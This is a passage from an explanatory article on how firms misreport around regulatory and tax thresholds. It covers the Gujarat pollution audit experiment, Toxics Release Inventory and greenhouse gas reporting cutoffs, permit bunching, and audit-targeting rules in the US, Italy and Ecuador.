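Temporary cleaning for audits is a lawful explanation for part of the gap, but it can't explain most of it. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, while teams from the colleges came unannounced, so a plant could have run its pollution controls properly only on the day of the audit. But plants in the new system also knew when their auditors were coming, and they had more reason to clean up for the day because those auditors were harder to influence. If temporary cleaning had caused most of the gap, it would have persisted in the new system,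 where it nearly disappeared.

The 28.8-point figure may not be exactly right for all plants that hired their own auditors, because the colleges gave priority to plants whose auditors were also working under the new system instead of drawing a purely random sample.

That choice, however, helped address the concern that more honest auditors might have volunteered for the new system. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. Over the two years, the same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants under the new system, where their incentives were different.

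Some false reporting continued under the new system. Thirty-nine percent of the auditors' particle readings were still in the range just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings.

#### Which change mattered

The experiment shows that the four changes worked in combination, but not how much each contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately. They also argue that some would fail alone. An auditor can take higher pay and still misreport if nobody checks the readings. Repeat measurements may do little if plants can still choose an auditor with a reputation for leniency.

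Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell gradually during the first year, then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second, when the auditors' bonus began. Reported pollution at the other plants did not rise in the same way. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, but the researchers had not assigned it at random, so something else could have changed for the same plants at the same time.

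Auditors also seem to have responded to the risk of being checked. At plants that hired their own auditors, an audit firm reported more accurately if the colleges had recently repeated its readings at another plant.

### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at both groups of plants. It included plants that had never filed an audit, which matters because about 30 percent of the plants filed none in a given year, and the dirtiest may have been the least likely to file.

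Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, although that estimate is only weakly significant. The fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, gives the overall reduction as 28 percent.

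Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the most polluting fifth of the readings, and a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group strongly influenced the estimate. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the average reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers consider the extreme readings genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

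The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Many plants were so far above the limit that they could cut pollution a great deal and still exceed it. One measure of water pollution is the amount of oxygen microbes use to break down the waste. This averaged 191 milligrams per liter, against a limit of 30, among plants whose wastewater received no further treatment elsewhere.

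The regulator's penalties explain why the dirtiest plants responded. When its inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in over 70 percent of cases. It did so in under 10 percent of cases when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit risked little from an accurate report.

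As a result, the readings that auditors invented were just below the limit, while most of the real cuts in pollution came from plants far above it. An analyst who looked only at readings near the limit would have seen the false reports disappear and missed almost all of the environmental benefit.

The cuts in pollution also depended on the regulator acting on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the utilities of about 10 percent of the plants. Where penalties are rare, the same reform might produce honest reports without changing pollution.

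Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. They warn that the value they put on pollution damage may not suit Gujarat, and that they counted only the equipment costs of reducing pollution. The experiment lasted two years, and over a longer period the colleges' engineers might begin to collude with the auditors.

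### What happened after the experiment

Gujarat adopted much of the new system. According to 3ie, an organization that funds evaluations of public programs, the regulator issued guidelines on January 23, 2015, that required random assignment of auditors and checks on their work. Software introduced that March assigns auditors automatically, so neither they nor officials can choose who audits a plant. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds that auditors now receive a predetermined fee. Plants pay this fee, whereas they did not pay for audits in the experiment.

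In a companion experiment, the researchers tried to reduce pollution in the state by increasing the number of government inspections. A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, reports that compliance improved only modestly. The extra inspections were also expensive, because the regulator had to inspect and threaten many more plants to get a few to clean up. This suggests that regulators still need to focus on the worst polluters, even when they inspect more often.

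A later trial in Surat used continuous monitors that send readings of particle emissions directly to the authorities. A randomly chosen half of the 344 factories in the monitoring program joined a market for emissions permits. J-PAL reports that their emissions were 20 to 30 percent lower than the other half's. Both halves were in the monitoring program, so the difference reflects the effect of the market rather than the monitors.

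In August 2025, India's environment ministry issued national rules for environmental auditors. Their audits will supplement government inspections, not replace them (*Corporate Affairs Bulletin*, 2025). The inspectors need the help because 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant (Mongabay India, *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities*, 2025).

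The national rules bar auditors from having financial or other ties to the companies they audit. But a company can hire its own auditor to check its compliance, and the rules leave fees to be set by later government guidelines. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* describes random allocation of auditors only as a possibility. At the end of December 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still choosing the agency to run the scheme and had just published a list of eligible bidders.

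## Emissions and chemical reports where the data stop at the cutoff

A regulator can randomly audit only the reports that factories have filed. In the factory example, all ten factories had to report, whatever they emitted. Suppose instead that only factories emitting 25,000 tons or more have to file. If no factory responded to the rule, factories C to J would report a total of 212,500 tons. Now suppose C, D and E cut their emissions to 24,800 tons each, while F, G and H each falsely calculate their emissions as 24,800 tons and don't file. Only I and J still file, and they report a total of 56,500 tons. Reported emissions have fallen by 156,000 tons, although true emissions have fallen by only 3,600.

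The data don't show why a factory is missing. Factory C burned less fuel, and Factory F lied about its fuel. Another factory might drop out by switching to a permitted calculation method that gives a lower figure, and a fourth might not file despite knowing that it emits 26,000 tons. A factory that closed would be missing too.

The density test compares the number of reports on the two sides of a threshold, so it doesn't work when there are no reports below it. An analyst can still look for a shortage just above the threshold. If she expects 40 factories to report between 25,000 and 26,000 tons, based on the counts at higher levels, and only 25 do, perhaps 15 have dropped out. But she has to estimate the expected number using data from only one side, and those 15 factories may never have existed. To learn more, she needs another source that covers factories below the threshold.

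### A threshold on chemical use

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public register of the toxic chemicals that American industrial plants release or send away as waste. Congress passed the law behind it in 1986, after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed an estimated 2,000 people. The proceedings of a workshop, EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), set out the thresholds at that time. A plant in a covered industry with at least ten full-time employees had to report on a listed chemical if, in one year, it

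- manufactured more than 25,000 pounds of it,
- processed more than 25,000 pounds, or
- otherwise used more than 10,000 pounds, for example as a cleaning solvent.

Lower thresholds applied to some chemicals that persist in the environment.

All these thresholds apply to the amount a plant handles, not the amount it releases. Suppose a furniture factory uses 10,400 pounds of a solvent one year to clean its machines. Of that, 9,000 pounds evaporate, and the factory has to report them. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds, of which about 8,570 evaporate, but it doesn't have to report them. The register shows a drop of 9,000 pounds, though the real drop is about 430.

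Each kind of use has its own threshold, so a plant could manufacture 24,000 pounds of a chemical, process 24,000 and otherwise use 9,000 without filing a report. A manager can also replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one, which may or may not be safer.

These gaps matter because many people use the register to judge whether pollution is falling. Reported releases fell by 45 percent between 1988 and 1995, and some researchers took this as evidence that public disclosure makes companies clean up.

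### Why Massachusetts plants stopped reporting

Massachusetts collects more information than the federal government does. Since 1990, plants there have had to report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release. A plant that passes a federal threshold for one chemical must report every listed chemical that it handles in total amounts above 10,000 pounds. The state form also includes an optional question about why a plant has stopped reporting a chemical.

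*What do we really know?* (Bennear 2008) uses these records to estimate how much of the fall in reported releases came from plants dropping below the threshold. An earlier version in the EPA proceedings, which Bennear wrote under the name Lori Snyder, gives the details. From 1990 to 1999, 1,092 plants filed 23,200 chemical reports. In 3,758 cases, a plant reported a chemical one year and not the next. Plants answered the optional question in about a third of these cases. In two thirds of their answers, they said they still used the chemical but in an amount below the threshold. They said they had eliminated it without a substitute in only 5 percent of answers, and that they had switched to another chemical in 7 percent.

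For the plants that didn't answer, she predicted the reason from their industry, the year, their past releases and how far their use had exceeded 10,000 pounds. Plants near the threshold were the most likely to drop below it. This could happen because managers cut their use slightly to avoid the paperwork, but it would also happen by chance, since an ordinary bad year for sales can take a plant from 10,400 pounds to 9,900 but not from 100,000 to 9,900.

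Nobody knows what these plants released after they stopped reporting, so she tried three assumptions. The first is that they released nothing, which people assume without noticing when they add up the register.

| Assumed releases after a plant drops below the threshold | Fall in releases at the plants' own sites, 1990–1999 | Fall in all releases, including waste sent elsewhere, 1991–1999 |
|---|---|---|
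| Zero | 75.7% | 53.9% |
| Shrinking at the average rate for plants that still report | 68.2% | 36.4% |
| The same as in the last report, forever | 43.1% | 30.9% |

The gap between the first and last rows is about 43 percent of the reported decline in both columns. The published conclusion that non-reporting below the threshold could explain up to 40 percent of the decline comes from this gap. Under the middle assumption, non-reporting would explain about a tenth of the decline for on-site releases and about a third for all releases.

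The upper figure is probably too high. The third assumption allows a plant that last reported releasing 15,000 pounds of a chemical to keep releasing that much while using less than 10,000 pounds, which is impossible. Bennear defends the assumption with 287 cases in which a plant dropped below the threshold and later came back. On average, these plants released 796 pounds more when they returned than when they left. But they came back because their use had risen, so they provide little evidence about the plants that stayed below the threshold.

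When she counted only the plants that gave the threshold as their reason, it explained at most 15 percent of the decline in total releases and 17 percent of the decline in on-site releases. These upper limits are too low because they count every plant that left the question blank as having stopped releasing the chemical.

The study also relies on the plants' own explanations. A plant that still used 12,000 pounds and had unlawfully stopped filing could have given the same answer as one that used 9,900. So the results show how much pollution may be missing from the register, but not how much of it was lawfully left out.

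#### Ranking plants

Environmental groups and regulators also use the register to rank plants. Bennear sorted the Massachusetts plants into four groups each year, from the lowest releases to the highest, first using only reported releases and then adding the largest plausible missing amounts. With the missing amounts added, 66 percent of the plants in the cleanest group moved to a dirtier one, while only 24 percent of those in the dirtiest group moved. A regulator using reported releases to identify the worst polluters would therefore make fewer mistakes than one using them to reward the cleanest plants.

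The published article reports an overall error of up to 45 percent of rankings, but the counts in the 2004 version suggest that it could be higher. For all releases, 2,950 of 6,590 rankings (45 percent) stayed the same and 55 percent changed. The error was 25 percent when only the plants that gave the threshold as their reason were included.

None of these percentages can be applied to the whole country. In the 1990s, the average Massachusetts plant reported releases of about 23,000 pounds a year, compared with 166,000 elsewhere, and the state had its own program to get plants to use fewer chemicals.

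#### When EPA lowered the threshold for lead

A regulator can find out what lies below a threshold by lowering it. For 2001, EPA cut the threshold for lead to 100 pounds. The number of facilities reporting lead rose from 1,997 to 8,444, and reported releases rose from 374 million pounds to 443 million. More than three quarters of the facilities reporting in 2001 hadn't reported lead the year before, but they added only 33.5 million pounds, or about 9 percent of the previous year's total.

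This gap is much smaller than the worst case in Massachusetts, but it measures only how much lead the previously unseen facilities released in one year. The Massachusetts figures measure how far a decade of departures could distort a trend, and an amount that is small relative to the total can still be a large part of a change.

John Dombrowski, an EPA official who commented on the Massachusetts study at the 2004 workshop, suggested following plants that had stopped reporting a chemical and had to start again when its threshold fell. Their new reports would show how much of it they released while using less than the old threshold. He said that adding the Massachusetts question to the federal form or abolishing the thresholds was "not going to happen."

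### Are the filed reports accurate?

The releases recorded in the register can also fall at plants that keep filing. The law doesn't require plants to measure their releases. They can use existing monitoring data or make a reasonable estimate, and a new estimation method can lower the figure when nothing else has changed. Dombrowski thought engineers' estimates were sometimes better than direct measurements. He also noted that plants could revise or withdraw old reports at any time, so a year's total can change long after the year ends.

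In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) compared the register with readings from EPA's air monitors. Plants reported large drops in their air emissions that didn't always show up in the monitor readings. De Marchi and Hamilton also looked at first digits, as Stoerk did with Beijing's air data. The monitor readings followed Benford's law, but the plants' reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not.

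Neither check is conclusive. A monitor picks up a chemical from traffic and small businesses as well as from the plants that report it, so its readings may stay high after the plants have really cut back. Engineers' estimates tend to be rounder than measurements and may repeat from year to year, which can distort the digits without any intent to deceive. And because both checks use only the reports that plants filed, they can't find a plant that should have filed and didn't.

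### Exceptions to the 25,000-ton threshold

Whether a facility must report under the federal greenhouse gas rule depends on more than the 25,000-ton threshold. According to eCFR's *Subpart A—General Provision* (2026), part of the continuously updated online federal regulations, some kinds of facilities must report however much they emit. A facility in a second list of industries must report if its combined emissions reach 25,000 tons. A facility in neither group must report only if its fuel-burning equipment emits at least 25,000 tons and has a combined rated capacity of at least 30 million British thermal units per hour.

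Operators do this calculation themselves, and for ordinary boilers and furnaces they may use any of four methods. If one method puts a plant below the threshold, the plant can lawfully stay out of the program, and EPA won't receive any of the figures. The calculation also leaves out carbon dioxide from burning biomass, so a mill that burns wood instead of coal may stay below 25,000 tons even if it emits as much carbon dioxide as before.

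Leaving the program is harder than staying out. A plant already in the program must keep filing for several years after its emissions fall, so its reports from those years show emissions below the threshold. When it leaves, it must tell EPA why its emissions fell, whereas answering the similar Massachusetts question is optional. A plant that has never filed does not have to explain anything. It is supposed to check again whether it must report whenever it expands, runs longer hours or changes its fuel, and EPA relies on it to do so.

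### Power plants on both sides of the threshold

Researchers have data on power plants below the threshold because other federal agencies and programs already collected it. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, took emissions and electricity output from eGRID, an EPA database that covers plants of all sizes. They studied 2,055 coal, oil and gas plants from 2004 to 2018, before and after the greenhouse gas program began in 2010.

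Some power plants must report under other rules no matter how much they emit, so the researchers couldn't use the 25,000-ton cutoff to decide which plants had to report. Instead, they looked up which plants had filed. The rest were exempt, but anyone could still find their emissions in the older data with more effort.

The study compares how the emission rate, in pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity, changed at reporting plants and at exempt plants over the same years. The rate fell by 7 percent at reporting plants relative to exempt ones, or about 130 pounds per megawatt-hour at an average plant.

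Plants supply the eGRID figures themselves, so the reported fall might not have been real. Yang and colleagues therefore made a second estimate from the amount of fuel each plant burned, and found a fall of about 4 percent. This differs from the eGRID estimate partly because of the method used. When they compared each plant with itself over time, the fall was 5.0 percent in the eGRID data and 4.2 percent in the fuel data. Plants also report their own fuel use, and the two samples cover different years, but the similar results are fairly good evidence that most of the change was real.

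It is less clear whether the reporting program caused the change. The odds that a plant changed its main fuel rose by 55 percent at reporting plants relative to exempt ones, but natural gas also became cheap compared with coal during those years. The researchers reply that cheap gas doesn't explain why a coal plant just above the threshold would be more likely to switch than one just below it, but their estimates don't compare such plants. At the average emission rate, a plant at the 25,000-ton threshold generates about 27,000 megawatt-hours a year, while the average plant in the study generated 1.3 million. Large plants may have had other reasons to switch.

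A lower emissions rate doesn't necessarily mean lower total emissions, since a cleaner plant may run more. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found that companies covered by the program reduced their emissions relative to business size more than other companies did, but not their total emissions.

#### Exempt plants with the same owners

Some companies own both reporting and exempt plants. Yang, Muller and Liang found that emission rates at these companies' exempt plants rose by 25 to 56 percent relative to plants whose owners had nothing to report. They found no fall in the rate across all of these companies' plants combined. They conclude that companies moved emissions to plants where fewer people would notice them, and they keep this conclusion in the journal version of the study.

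If this is right, the program's own data overstate its benefits even when every report is accurate. The shift is closer to the boiler-house arrangement in the factory example, in which emissions move to a site that doesn't have to report them, so it isn't misreporting.

The evidence for the shift is weaker than the evidence for the 7 percent fall. The 56 percent estimate comes from a comparison between different companies. When the researchers compared each company with itself, the rise was 25 percent and only weakly significant. About 93 percent of the yearly company records belong to owners of at least one reporting plant, which leaves about 50 records for the comparison group. The finding of no overall fall is also imprecise. When each company is compared with itself, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 7 percent to a rise of about 21 percent.

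It is also unclear whether the companies moved production to their smaller plants. NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), a summary by the organization that circulated the study, says they apparently did. But moving 1,000 megawatt-hours from a large plant to a small one needn't change either plant's emission rate. A higher rate means that the small plants emitted more per unit of electricity, perhaps because they burned dirtier fuel or because their owners kept less efficient equipment running.

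### Permits below the major-source threshold

Air pollution permits avoid the problem of missing reports in another way. A plant needs a permit whether or not its potential to emit makes it a "major source" under the Clean Air Act, so the records continue below the threshold. This allowed Ozaltun and colleagues to observe bunching there. Their data contain 426,968 yearly records from 46,348 facilities, and about half of the records are from Illinois. The threshold is 100 tons a year in 82 percent of the records and 25 or 10 tons in the rest.

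Plants have good reason to stay below the major-source threshold. Major sources scored half a standard deviation higher on an enforcement index that combines inspections, violations and penalties.

Plants just below the threshold may really be smaller, or they may only look smaller in their permits. A plant's potential to emit, the most it could release under its permit, can fall without any change in current pollution. In 2019, for example, ExxonMobil amended a permit for its chemical works in Baton Rouge to remove rubber-making units that had already shut down.

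Ozaltun and colleagues compare the permitted figures with actual emissions from state inventories. Plants within 20 tons of the threshold emitted, on average, only about a fifth of their potential. Most of them could therefore have understated their potential considerably and still have emitted less than the permit allowed, so an absence of violations would be very weak evidence that the stated potential was accurate.

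A better test is whether plants just below the threshold emit an unusually large share of their potential. Suppose three plants could each emit 120 tons but emit 24, and all three want a permit for 98 tons.

| What the plant does | Potential in the permit (tons) | Actual emissions (tons) | Actual as a share of potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraps some of its equipment | 98 | 19.6 | 20% |
| Accepts a legal limit on hours that it never runs anyway | 98 | 24 | 24.5% |
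| Understates its potential | 98 | 24 | 24.5% |

If the share doesn't rise just below the threshold, paper changes probably aren't the main cause of the bunching. If it does rise, the comparison can't show whether the cause is lawful, because the second plant, which accepted a binding limit, and the third, which deceived the regulator, have identical figures. Some real cuts would also raise the share. A plant that used to emit 110 of its potential 120 tons and now keeps to a limit of 98 could go from emitting 92 percent of its potential to as much as 100 percent.

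The signal would also be faint. If a quarter of the plants just below the threshold were like the second or third plant and the others emitted 20 percent of their potential, the average would rise only to 21 percent. The test also needs accurate figures for actual emissions. If a state takes these from the plants' own calculations, a plant that understates its potential and its emissions by the same proportion will pass.

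In slides from September 2025, the researchers chart the share on both sides of the threshold but don't draw a conclusion about manipulation. An inspector would have to compare the permit with the equipment on site to tell the second plant from the third.

### The proposal to end greenhouse gas reporting

Even facilities that emit well above 25,000 tons may soon stop reporting their greenhouse gas emissions. EPA's proposal of September 16, 2025, would end reporting for most industries, including local natural gas distribution, and suspend it until 2034 for the rest of the oil and gas industry. Barrett, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) write in *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* that this would end or severely delay data collection from more than 8,000 facilities.

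The proposal was still pending in October 2026. In February, EPA postponed the deadline for 2025 reports from March 31 to October 30. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) left the rest of the proposal to one or more later decisions. According to Chemnick's *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (2026), the agency expected to finish the repeal by October. Instead, it postponed the deadline again that month.

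Not all companies that report want the program to end. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) describes an oil and gas industry that was trying to weaken the methane rules while keeping the federal reporting system, which it relies on.

If EPA adopts the proposal, researchers could still follow power plants through eGRID, which draws on separate reports of fuel, output and emissions. Most other industries had no comparable plant-level data before the program began.

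## Choosing which reports below a threshold to audit

A regulator that receives reports from both sides of a threshold can see where they cluster and send its auditors there. The auditors will find more misreporting if more of the extra reports in the cluster are false.

### What audits just below the threshold would find

Suppose 1,000 factories would report between 24,000 and 25,000 tons if there were no yearly charge, but 1,400 do with the charge. If 60 percent of the 400 extra reports are false, 240 factories in this band lied to get below the threshold. The regulator can't tell which reports are the extra ones, so it picks factories from the whole band at random. About 17 percent of its audits (240 ÷ 1,400) find a factory that lied because of the threshold.

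Audits yield much less if most of the excess comes from real cuts. In the table, a factory caught misreporting pays the $50,000 charge plus a $200,000 penalty.

| Share of the excess that is false | False reports in the band | Audits that find one | Average recovered per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 2.9% | $7,100 |
| 60% | 240 | 17.1% | $42,900 |
| 100% | 400 | 28.6% | $71,400 |

If an audit costs $10,000, audits pay for themselves only when more than 4 percent of them find a false report. Even if all the excess reports are false, over 70 percent of the audits will find nothing, because 1,000 of the factories would have been in the band anyway.

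A larger share of audits will find a false report if the regulator audits a narrower band. Suppose 300 of the 400 extra reports are between 24,900 and 25,000 tons, where the regulator would expect only 100 reports. That band then contains 400 reports in total, of which 180, or 45 percent, are false.

Audits of reports clustered just below a threshold can also be less likely to find false ones than audits anywhere else. Suppose 5 percent of tax returns are false at every income, including 50 of the 1,000 returns in the band just below a tax threshold. If 400 more people move into the band by actually earning less, and report their income honestly, only 3.6 percent of its 1,400 returns are false.

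### Cutoff rules

These calculations treat the reports as fixed, but people report differently once they expect audits. Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework*, compared random audits with a *cutoff rule*, under which the tax authority audits only people who report less than a set income. They found that cutoff rules do at least as well as random audits and sometimes better.

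Suppose incomes are spread evenly between $20,000 and $40,000, the tax rate is 30 percent, the fine is twice the unpaid tax, and the authority can audit a fifth of all returns. If it chooses which returns to audit at random, someone who hides $1,000 has an 80 percent chance of saving $300 and a 20 percent chance of losing $600. Hiding income pays on average, so people who care only about the average outcome will all report $20,000.

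Now suppose the authority audits a third of the returns below $32,000 and none of the others, which takes the same number of audits. People who earn less than $32,000 no longer gain on average by hiding income, so they have no reason to lie. Everyone who earns more reports exactly $32,000. The authority collects an average of $8,520 per person, compared with $7,800 (including fines) under random audits. But a person who earns $40,000 can hide $8,000 without any risk.

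The best rule can be slightly more complicated. *Hierarchical Design and Enforcement of Income-Tax Policies* (Sanchez and Sobel, 1993) studies a government that sets taxes and leaves their collection to a separate agency. If taxpayers care only about how much they pay on average, the agency's best policy divides reported incomes into at most three groups. It might audit low reports often, middling ones less often and high ones never.

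The same reasoning applies to the factories. A factory that falsely reports less than 25,000 tons saves $50,000, and pays $250,000 if the regulator catches it. Auditing 20 percent of the reports below the threshold is enough to make lying unprofitable, provided every audit uncovers the truth. If auditors miss half of the false reports, the regulator has to audit 40 percent.

Auditing 20 percent of the reports between 24,000 and 25,000 tons takes 280 audits. But a factory that knows where the band begins can report 23,990 tons and avoid the same charge, so the cluster will move to just below 24,000. A cutoff rule closes this gap by applying the 20 percent rate to every report below 25,000 tons, but it costs more. If 8,000 factories report less than 25,000 tons, the regulator needs 1,600 audits, mostly of small factories that never had a reason to lie. It could save money by auditing much lower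 reports less often, since a factory that emits 26,000 tons would have to hide more fuel to report so little, which is riskier.

### Keeping the promise to audit

When a cutoff rule works, the audits find no false reports. Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 article about Reinganum and Wilde's research, points out that the only people the authority audits are those with no incentive to lie. If the authority stops the audits because they seem like a waste of money, people with high incomes will start to report low ones. In the factory example, the 240 false reports disappear, and each audit costs $10,000 without recovering anything. A regulator that has to justify its budget with the fines it collects will be tempted to do fewer audits.

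Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1984), in *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors*, worked out what happens when the authority can't commit to an audit policy in advance. In their model, people have either a high or a low income, and the authority decides whom to audit after seeing the reports. If it has enough money and fines are high enough, some people with high incomes lie and the authority audits some of the low reports. Some lying has to persist, because otherwise audits wouldn't be worth their cost. For the factories, this means that about 4 percent of the reports the regulator audits would be false.

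If the authority can't afford all the audits it wants to do, the model generally predicts that everyone with a high income lies, because each false report makes the others less likely to be audited. A regulator with money for 100 audits can check a quarter of 400 suspicious reports, but only a tenth of 1,000.

That prediction is too pessimistic for real taxpayers, many of whom report honestly even when they would gain by lying. But the IRS really was short of money. Graetz and colleagues cite figures showing that in 1979 it matched tax returns with other records and found 9.4 million cases of underreporting, but investigated only 3.6 million of them. Those investigations brought in about ten dollars for every dollar they cost.

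According to a Caltech article, automatic matching is the closest the IRS comes to a binding promise to audit. The article says that anyone who reports less in wages than their employer did is certain to be audited. The 1979 figures suggest that the IRS followed up fewer than four in ten mismatches, though people who believed they would be audited would still have had a reason to report their wages correctly.

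### When people know where the audits fall

Italy had something close to a public cutoff rule for audits. Under its Sector Studies system, small businesses used free tax agency software to estimate their revenue from details such as their costs, staff and premises. A business that declared at least the estimated amount was safe from audits based on the system, so the favorable side of this threshold was above it.

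*Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori, 2024) examines more than 26 million of these files. Between 2007 and 2010, nearly ten times as many businesses declared up to 1 percent more than their threshold as would have without the rule. The software came out months after the end of the tax year, so few businesses could have reached the threshold by changing what they produced. The clustering was also stronger in places with more tax evasion.

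From 2011, Italy gradually extended a reform that gave businesses above their thresholds more protection from audits and promised closer scrutiny of those below. Businesses on both sides moved toward their thresholds, so some of those above declared less than they otherwise would have. But average reported profits in the affected sectors rose by 16.2 percent over six years. A rule can therefore produce a large cluster of false reports and still raise the total that people declare. Di Gregorio and colleagues conclude that the public rule worked better than a secret one, but this depends on their theoretical model because the reform replaced one public rule with another.

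The Italian thresholds differed from business to business, so a business couldn't avoid attention simply by reporting on the safe side of one well-known number. An environmental regulator could similarly predict each factory's emissions from its output and equipment, and announce that it will audit reports far below the prediction.

#### American corporations with $10 million in assets

In the United States, companies responded to a jump in audit rates only when it was large. *Corporate Taxpayer Responses to Size-Based Enforcement and Disclosure Thresholds* (DeBacker, Towery and Adhikari, 2025) studies ordinary corporations from 2000 to 2010. A special IRS division handled companies with at least $5 million in assets until 2002, when the threshold rose to $10 million. Companies did not bunch below either threshold at first, even though the audit rate in 2002 and 2003 was already 7.5 percentage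 points higher just above $10 million than just below it.

In 2004 and 2005 the difference in audit rates was 13.7 percentage points, and companies near the threshold reduced their reported assets by about $500,000, or 5 percent. When the difference shrank to about 4 points in 2009 and 2010, the bunching disappeared. Companies could follow these changes because the IRS publishes audit rates by company size each year.

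Large corporations also had to start filing a more detailed form in 2004, but this probably didn't cause the bunching, because the requirement continued after the bunching ended. S corporations, which the IRS rarely audits, had to start filing the form in 2006 and did not bunch that year or the next. They did bunch in 2008 and 2009, and neither explanation accounts for that well.

Companies may not have bunched before 2004 because the extra audit risk cost them too little to be worth avoiding. DeBacker and colleagues estimate that an audit costs a company of this size about $6,700 in staff time and adds about $50,000 to its tax bill, so an extra 7.5 percent chance of an audit costs about $4,250 a year. Companies may also have needed time to notice the difference in audit rates. Even the larger gap cost only about $7,800, which seems small compared with half a million dollars of assets. But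 some companies can reduce their assets cheaply, for example by using spare cash to repay a loan.

The companies in the cluster may really have had fewer assets. A company that hides assets but not the profit they earn should look unusually profitable for its size, and these companies did not. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive. It is weak because hiding 5 percent of a company's assets would raise an 8 percent return only to 8.4 percent. But the companies also had less reason to understate assets than the Spanish firms had to understate sales, because understating assets doesn't directly lower the tax bill. If most of the response was real, auditors who looked for hidden assets just below $10 million would have found few.

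#### Guessing at an audit rule in Ecuador

People may also infer an audit rule that the authority never announced. In June 2009, after Ecuadorians had filed their tax returns for 2008, the tax authority told everyone who had deducted more than $7,500 in personal expenses to itemize them on an extra form. The tax rules stayed the same, but people could amend their returns.

*Less is More?* (Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2021) studied 61,239 employees who amended their tax returns. The new form didn't apply to those who had deducted $7,500 or less, but they raised their deductions by an average of $1,543, from an average of $882. The year was over, so they couldn't have changed what they spent. Lopez-Luzuriaga argues that they took the $7,500 threshold as a sign that the tax authority wouldn't look closely at smaller claims. Those who had claimed more than $7,500 cut their deductions by an average of $2,497,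 but they were a much smaller group, and the amended returns together lowered reported tax by about $3.5 million.

Some of the new claims were probably honest. The publicity may have reminded people of a deduction they had never used, and people also amend their returns for other reasons. To allow for this, Lopez-Luzuriaga compared people who amended their returns for 2008 with those who amended their returns for 2009, when everyone had known about the form from the start. The increase for 2008 was only $416 larger. Just 3.6 percent of employees amended their returns, so the results don't show how the rest would have responded.

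### Mixing targeted and random audits

A regulator that audits only one band can't tell when false reports have moved elsewhere. It can guard against this by reserving some audits for reports that look ordinary. For example, if it can carry out 200 audits, it could randomly choose 140 factories in the band and 60 outside it.

If 24 of the 140 reports are false, then about 17 percent of all reports in the band are false, give or take six percentage points. False reports then make up between 40 and 80 percent of the excess, provided that factories in the band had no other reason to lie. If six of the 60 other reports are also false, then misreporting extends well beyond the cluster.

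An authority can also use random audits to learn which reports to target. According to Caltech, the IRS in the 1980s carried out about 50,000 exhaustive random audits every two or three years and used the results to build a secret formula that scored all other returns. It then audited those with high scores. Norway has randomly assigned audits within a targeted group, wage earners with high deductions. *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits* (Løyland, Raaum and colleagues, 2019) used this random assignment to study how the effect of an audit on later returns varied with a taxpayer's risk score.

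Without a random sample, it's hard to judge how well targeting works. China's environment ministry made nearly 40 percent fewer site visits in 2025, but the share of visits that found a problem rose by 10 to 25 percentage points, according to Caixin's *China Uses Satellites and AI to Ramp Up Pollution Crackdown* (2026). Officials credited 204,000 remote inspections, which use tools such as satellites and data analysis.

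Judging by these figures, inspectors wasted fewer trips, but they did not necessarily catch more polluters on site. Suppose they used to find a problem on 30 of every 100 visits. If the number of visits fell to 60 and the rate rose by 15 points, they would now find 27. Remote inspections may have found further violations, but inspectors would have to visit randomly chosen sites to learn how many they still miss.

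Nobody seems to have published an experiment that aimed audits or letters specifically at people just below a threshold. The Danish audit letters, for example, went to a random selection of taxpayers. A regulator could test the idea by writing to a randomly chosen half of the 1,400 factories in the band. If more factories in that half than in the other report above 25,000 tons the next year, some of the earlier reports were probably false.

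### Finding those who never file

When only factories above the threshold have to file, the regulator has to use other records, such as fuel deliveries, operating permits or satellite images, to find factories that should have filed. Suppose the threshold is 25,000 tons and fuel suppliers' records suggest that 900 factories exceeded it, but only 840 filed. Some of the other 60 may have stored or resold the fuel instead of burning it. The regulator should start with any whose deliveries imply emissions of around 40,000 tons, because a factory estimated at 25,500 could easily have been below the threshold.

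In Ecuador, only 49.5 percent of the people who had to file the itemizing form did so. In later years the tax authority sent employers lists of employees who had to file it and asked the employers to notify those employees. It could identify them because their deductions appeared on tax returns it already had, but a factory that has never filed anything is harder to find.

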